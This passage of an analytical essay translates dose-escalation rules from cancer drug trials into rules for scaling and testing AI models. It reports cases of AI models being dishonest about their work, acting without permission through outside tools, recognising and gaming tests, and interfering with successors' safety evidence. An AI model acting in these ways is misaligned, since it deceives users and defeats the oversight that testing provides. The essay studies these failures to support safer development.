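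*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, design and training settings. This holds as long as the text used in pretraining, the main first stage of training, stays the same. The finding gives developers a firmer basis for forecasts, but they often want to change the text, and later training stages add further abilities.

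### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by combining many tasks into one measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. One way to write the fitted curve is:

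p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and k is the steepness. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 110 minutes would complete 80 percent of tasks that take people 27 minutes and 20 percent of tasks that take them a little over seven hours. People therefore cannot rely on a model with a 110-minute horizon to complete a 110-minute task.

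Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Extending the trend, they predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or just under four years at one doubling every seven months.

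The pace has since proved faster. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in 2026, the estimates for recent models rose about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, the same six and a half doublings take two years. The essay forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow so quickly.

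METR's later work at Anthropic points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment, which drew on a different capability index and on unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was probably too low, though its upper end roughly meets the lower end of METR's interval, which runs from about 1.3 to 3.

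Extrapolation remains hard to replace. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that extending present trends is a strong baseline. Anyone who had expected progress to stop in 2025 would have done much worse than someone who extended the seven-month trend. But even if a forecast gets the direction right, progress twice as fast as predicted can leave half as much time to prepare safeguards.

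The measure also has statistical weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses METR's public data on 228 tasks, using a curve with the same steepness for every model. Overall, the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well, but the relation bends markedly between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single smooth curve fits poorly there. GPT-4's estimated horizon of four minutes falls in this range, which makes the early part of the trend less certain than the chart's straight line suggests.

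### Dangerous abilities and misbehaviour

Some misbehaviour is too rare to show up in tests. If one request in a million leads a model to give dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing, but a billion requests from users would produce about 1,000 cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict such cases. They estimate each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how the highest probability grows as they add requests. In a simplified example, the highest probability is one in 10 million among 100 requests, one in a million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, it reaches one in 100 among 10 million requests.

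The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, could forecast several kinds of misbehaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. These included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and trying to gain power. A developer could use such a forecast to fix a problem before releasing a model to the public.

The method predicts how the same model will behave when it is used more, which is like predicting what will happen when many more patients take a dose that doctors have already tried. It does not predict how a larger model will behave. It also depends on the test requests resembling what users will send, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that nobody tested.

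Developers have had little success forecasting when a larger model will become dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to keep a model from becoming dangerous before the next test. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of changes that, a year later, the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company's techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

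By 2026 Anthropic was less sure that AI systems change smoothly with scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

It has also become harder to establish what a finished model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing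 far faster than our annual report can track*. If the models could not have helped, the safeguards were unnecessary, but finding that out does not require anyone to be harmed.

### When developers test

Early safety policies based the timing of tests on growth in compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Both companies dropped these figures when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

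OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead requires an assessment of each new frontier model that the company plans to release. Google DeepMind also publishes an assessment with its major models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation

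It also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic still schedules its risk assessments partly by the calendar. Its original policy also required tests every three months. In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, the company lengthened the interval to six months, saying that more time would produce better tests. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now publishes periodic risk reports covering all its deployed models, including one that February and another in August. It issues updates between reports when a single model changes the risk. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, was still current on Anthropic's policy page in December.

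So none of the three companies still ties its tests to a fixed increase in compute. The change is reasonable because fine-tuning and better tools can raise a model's abilities with little extra compute. But a test before release comes after the developer has trained the model, and often after its staff have begun using it. At METR's estimated pace, models also improve about as much in the six months between reports as they used to in a year.

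One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed it. METR's estimate of a doubling uses a later baseline, and its interval is wide enough to leave room for dispute. Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply if nobody can measure the quantity precisely.

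Anthropic has begun to treat the pace of AI development as something to control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap in which the company promises a policy on how fast AI development should go. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November, before that policy was due, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

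### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind tracks its models on an internal capability index. Scores had been rising at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, and did not see AI significantly speeding up its research.

Outside measurements also show a large improvement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Argon 53 points on its index. Google's last model of a similar class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was released over seven months earlier and scored 30. The comparison slightly exaggerates the surprise, because the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so Argon exceeded Google's own trend but only matched a competitor's model.

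If extra compute explains the jump, the mistake was to extend a trend over time when the increase in compute was larger than usual. A forecast based on compute might have come closer. But if AI was speeding up the research, the next model could beat the trend again without an unusual increase in compute. Google DeepMind's public statements leave some doubt about which explanation is right. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

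### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a different kind of surprise in the same month, involving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

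OpenAI cancelled the model's release, saying in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Someone with a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would still have been too optimistic if they had assumed it would behave at least as well as the last one. Greater ability can also make poor behaviour worse, since a model that can work longer alone has more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

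The tests stopped the model's public release, but only weeks before the planned launch, after OpenAI had paid for the training. The company told the Journal that it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It released the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

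## Which dose-finding rules carry over to AI scaling

Several writers have compared AI development with drug testing. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) maps the development of AI tools for cybersecurity onto the phases of a vaccine trial, and *Certified Safe* (2024) compares possible approval rules for advanced AI with those for drugs and aircraft. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration could license AI models, and find that this approach suits AI poorly in several respects. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (November 2024), a physician who writes as mxschons calculates how many tests AI developers would have to run before they could make the kind of safety claims that drug companies make.

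These comparisons concern the phases of drug testing and the approval of finished products, rather than the choice of the next dose within a phase I trial. The translation of the CRM's safety rules in this table is an inference from the clinical evidence, and it remains untested:

| Rule in a modified CRM | Rule for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Start at a low dose | Give every new model limited access and few tools at first, however safe it seems |
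| Never skip a dose level | Never use more than four times the effective compute of the largest fully tested model |
| Treat a cohort before each decision | Finish a preset number of tests at each step |
| Never escalate right after a DLT | After a serious failure, train no larger model and widen no access until fresh tests are clean |

A serious failure takes the place of a DLT. The developer has to define it before testing, for example as helping someone make a weapon or getting around a restriction on the model's access.

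### Starting with limited access

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a non-binding list of possible practices, recommends small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones. A developer might let its own staff use a model first, then a few outside users, then the public, and only later connect it to more tools. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would come last because the developer could not recall copies that others had made.

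Suppose a model fails seriously once in 10,000 uses. If 1,000 people each use it ten times a day, there will be about one serious failure a day, but with 100 million people there will be about 100,000 on the first day. A developer that notices failures quickly and can withdraw the model therefore avoids nearly all the harm by starting small.

Starting low also does less harm in AI scaling than in medicine. A cancer patient who gets too low a dose may have no time for a second treatment, but people who get a restricted AI model can still do useful work with it and switch to the full version later.

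But limited access doesn't protect everyone. Patients in a drug trial take the risk themselves, while a single user of an AI model could harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. The number of early users therefore matters less than how much harm the most dangerous of them could do.

Harm can also begin before any release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually goes unused, whereas thieves could copy a model's weights and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how a model that an AI company's staff rely on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Heavy internal use is therefore a high dose even if no customer has access.

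This rule carries over well if the developer applies it from the start of training. The developer has to protect the model against theft first, then limit what it can do inside the company.

### Fourfold steps in compute

The second rule has the same form as the no-skipping rule in a drug trial:

next run = the smaller of F and 4C

Here C is the effective compute of the largest model that has passed all its tests, and F is the effective compute of the largest run the developer's forecast supports. Even if the forecast supports a hundredfold increase, the rule allows at most a fourfold increase at each step. The developer would train models at 4, 16, 64 and 100 times the original compute, with a full round of tests after each.

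The figure of four comes from Anthropic's first policy, and the clinical evidence doesn't favour it over any other. Smaller steps give more warning but cost more. The last column of this table gives the compute spent on the intermediate models as a share of the final run, assuming that each is a separate model and that all growth comes from raw compute:

| Size of each step | Steps to reach 100 times | Extra training compute |
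|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 126% |
| 4 times | 4 | 84% |
| 10 times | 2 | 10% |

Developers can recover some of this cost by selling the intermediate models. They can also pause one long run for testing at 4, 16 and 64 times the compute, which adds little to the cost of training. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* warned that a partly trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning would add, so tests during a pause may underestimate the model.

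*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar sequence for a US-led partnership to build advanced AI. The partnership's members would decide on each new computing cluster and training run only after the previous one had succeeded, much as CERN, the physics laboratory, did with its particle accelerators. The paper's reasons are mainly about money and trust, but each decision would also give the members a chance to stop.

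Equal steps in compute may be very unequal steps in risk. Suppose a dangerous task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and every fourfold increase in compute halves the model's error rate:

| Compute | Errors per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 5% | 8% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 256 | 1.25% | 53% |

The first increase adds half a percentage point and the third adds 20. A developer could follow the rule and still make a dangerous jump, as with badly spaced dose levels. The rule does at least prevent a developer from moving from the top row to the bottom one in a single step.

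Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer was meant to limit "overshooting", which critics also worried about with the CRM. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the buffer lowers the warning threshold to 100. A model with 99 units passes the tests. If the next model has four times as much compute, or 396 units, it sets off the warning while still below 600. A hundredfold increase would instead take it to 9,900 units, far above the danger point.

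The compute limit works only if the developer knows how ability depends on compute, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it could not estimate the buffer with confidence. The developer therefore also needs a limit based on measured ability. For example, it could switch from fourfold to twofold steps once a model starts to pass the easier parts of a dangerous task.

A model's abilities can also improve without a larger training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules based on pretraining could miss gains made in other ways. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods could lead to a full assessment, even without a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic counted months because it had no better way to measure these improvements.

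A model might use only twice the training compute of its predecessor but have 30 times as long to work on each problem. A developer who looked only at training compute would count this as half a step. A safer version of the rule would count a large increase in working time, or a powerful new tool, as a separate step.

### How many clean tests a step needs

The cohort rule translates into a number of tests. As with patients, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper bound on p at 95 percent confidence:

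p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero. Without a prior, the CRM wrongly estimates the risk as zero when nobody has had a DLT.

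Three patients without a DLT rule out only risks above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An AI developer can rule out much smaller risks because it can repeat automated tests thousands of times. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure at each step, or 120,000 over the four steps that make up a hundredfold increase.

Public test sets are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of harmful requests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The table extends its calculations to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000:

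| Test set | Prompts | Upper bound if no prompt leads to harm | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% | 97% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% | 95% |
| Largest set reviewed | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% | 81% |
| Proposed cohort | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 0 | 5% |

A clean result doesn't show that the remaining risk is real, either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when no failures are observed, the standard method gives a lower bound of zero. A critic who suspects a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and a developer who believes it is zero can both cite the same 30,000 tests.

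Requiring a perfect score would also hold back some good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses fails at a tenth of the allowed rate, but it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests. If the developer instead plans from the start for 47,400 tests and allows one failure, a pass supports the same bound of 1 in 10,000, and this model's chance of passing rises from 74 to 92 percent.

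Tests that need skilled people are expensive to repeat. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* considers groups that could each spend about $1 million trying to misuse a model. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such groups would succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 trials, at a cost of $3 billion. The essay estimates that a large phase 3 drug trial costs about $30 million. Cheap attempts are easier to collect. For example, players of an online game called Gandalf have tried to break its AI safeguards in over a million sessions.

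This rule carries over directly to failures that a computer can test for and recognise. It gives too little protection against rare catastrophes, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about 100 failures in a million uses. Most developers couldn't afford enough tests to show that the rate of catastrophes is low enough, so they would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the ability to cause one.

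### When thousands of tests are worth only a few

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but AI tests often resemble each other. Suppose a developer writes 300 basic requests and rewords each one 100 times. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, a standard survey correction is to divide the total by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 30,000 tests are then equivalent to about 594 independent ones, and seeing no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 200.

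Dependence also matters when a developer relies on several safeguards. Suppose harm can occur only if two safeguards fail on the same request, and each has passed 3,000 separate tests, which bounds its failure rate at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds to get 1 in a million assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but the same clever request might defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. If both fail together with probability q, each must fail at least that often, so the chance of 6,000 clean tests is at most (1 − q)^6,000. This gives a much weaker bound of about 1 in 2,000.

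An AI model may behave differently when tested, whereas a drug's toxicity doesn't depend on whether doctors are watching. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on whether training might lead models to behave well during tests and not afterwards. Anthropic's current policy says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model recognised 99 percent of 30,000 tests and behaved well only in those, only 300 results would reflect how it behaves in real use. The bound would then be 1 in 100, and the developer might not know it. More tests of the same kind would help little. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding studies of what happens inside the model and tests in realistic settings.

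Some failures are of a kind nobody thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem by bounding the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure. The study simulated 1,000 evaluations, each with 3,000 sessions drawn from a set of 4,961. The researchers knew the failure types for the whole set, so they could compare the bound with the actual chance.

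A simple version of this idea counts the failure types that have appeared exactly once. If 3,000 sessions contain six such types, the chance that the next session shows a new type is roughly 6 in 3,000, or 0.2 percent. But this holds only if real users behave like the people in the sample. A new tool or a new group of users could bring failures that the sample could not contain.

The comparison with drug trials is weakest for predicting how the next model will behave. Each patient in a phase I trial is a new person, so results from several patients are evidence about people in general. Thirty thousand tests of one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but only one observation of what happens when a developer scales up. Even if the next step resembles the earlier ones, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a bad surprise is 53 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) after four steps without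 one.

Harm may also take time to appear. If only one harm in ten is detected within a month, 30,000 uses in a month with no detected harm provide about as much evidence of safety as 3,000 uses with complete follow-up. Tests before release can't solve this problem, so the developer has to keep monitoring for harm afterwards. Drug companies have a mixed record on follow-up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 five years later.

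### After a serious failure

After a serious failure, an AI developer that hasn't published the model's weights can restrict or withdraw the model, much as doctors lower a dose. Before scaling up again, the developer should find and fix the cause and run new tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. Under this rule, OpenAI could release a more capable successor only after the successor had passed new tests for the same problems.

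Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule. If tests showed that a model was close to a dangerous threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights, investigate and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

A strict version of the rule would stop development too often. The model that fails once in 100,000 uses would have a 26 percent chance of causing a pause at each step, and a 70 percent chance of causing at least one over four steps if its successors were equally safe. Cheung's definition of coherence for cohorts suggests comparing the observed failure rate with a target instead. A developer could do this for moderate failures and still stop after a single very serious one.

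Repeated retesting can also let a model pass by chance. Suppose a model fails 1 in 10,000 tests and each attempted fix leaves that rate unchanged. It has only a 5 percent chance of getting through a round of 30,000 tests without a failure, but a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. The developer can limit this risk by making each round longer. If it requires 36,900 tests without a failure in the second round and 43,800 in the third, and keeps halving the chance of a lucky pass after that, the total chance stays below 10 percent. Each round also needs new prompts, since a fix may work only for the requests that exposed the problem.

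The rule gives companies a reason not to call something a failure. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic saw this problem in its earlier policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive to decide otherwise. The rViscumin committee had good medical reasons for reclassifying a DLT, but a company that reclassifies its own failure may save itself months of work. The rule therefore carries over only if the developer defines serious failures in advance and lets someone independent decide whether one has occurred.

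### Delay, rivals and the value of forecasts

Testing at every step takes time. If each round takes six weeks, four steps take 24 weeks, while a single large jump takes six. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an advanced model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large firms can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, while start-ups and universities cannot. Both arguments are against government approval, but the one about delay applies just as much to a company's own testing rule.

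A developer can avoid some of the delay. *Certified Safe* notes that each phase of a drug trial needs its own approval, which can take 30 days, while training a frontier model takes months. The developer and any regulator can use those months to plan the tests. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that training could continue during an evaluation. Continuing to train is safe only if the size of the buffer is known, so a developer that can't estimate it should wait for the results.

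Delay is harder to accept when competitors don't wait. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. For this reason, in February 2026 the company dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

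The 18 extra weeks in the example would use up a four-month lead, so the objection is serious for the compute rule. It is less serious for the others, because giving a new model to a small group first, or holding back wider access after a failure, may add only weeks. A developer could adopt those rules on its own and make the slower ones depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic now promises something similar. If it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model and that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. It also paused general releases in November 2026, although its policy no longer implied that it would.

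Rivals may eventually follow, too. Carpenter and Ezell describe how European countries once had weaker rules for approving drugs than the United States and later moved towards the American standard. But that took decades, and AI developers may not have as long.

Another objection is that fixed steps waste good forecasts. A forecast might show that a model with only twice the compute would be dangerous, and a developer that followed only the fourfold limit would scale past that point. The formula therefore uses the smaller of the fourfold limit and the limit implied by the forecast, so the developer can use a forecast to take a shorter step, or none, but never a longer one.

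In the hundredfold example, the restriction would have made the developer use 84 percent more compute and take 18 more weeks, with no benefit if the forecast was right and the larger model was safe. That would be hard to justify if only training loss mattered, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs, but forecasts of dangerous abilities have no comparable record.

AI developers hope never to see a catastrophe, and they may never see one. Their forecasts of catastrophe would then remain like the Paris model before its first dose-limiting toxicity, when an outside limit is most useful. Milder failures can supply some of the missing data, as lesser side effects do in some two-stage designs, but developers have to assume that the rates of mild and serious failures rise together.

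### What a developer would have to measure

To apply these rules, a developer needs to know each model's effective compute and what the finished system can do with its best tools and plenty of working time. The developer also needs a failure rate, with an upper bound, for each kind of harm, and records of how long it took to discover past harms. It should also estimate how often its models recognise that they are being tested.

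Developers also need to record their forecasts and compare them with the results. The UK government's document suggests testing smaller models first to see how dangerous abilities grow with size, then testing during training to find errors in the predictions. Before every step, a developer could write down a range that it is 90 percent confident will contain each important result. If a result fell above its range, the next step would be twofold instead of fourfold. After several steps, the developer would also know whether its ranges had been too narrow.

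For misuse, the relevant quantity is how much a model adds to what people can already do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together, with confidence intervals. It also recommends that researchers run large enough studies and register their plans in advance.

Such studies need far more people than current assessments, which typically involve three to ten experts, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task without a model and 15 percent can with one. A developer would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If only ten people tried the task with the model's help, there would be a one in five chance that all ten failed.
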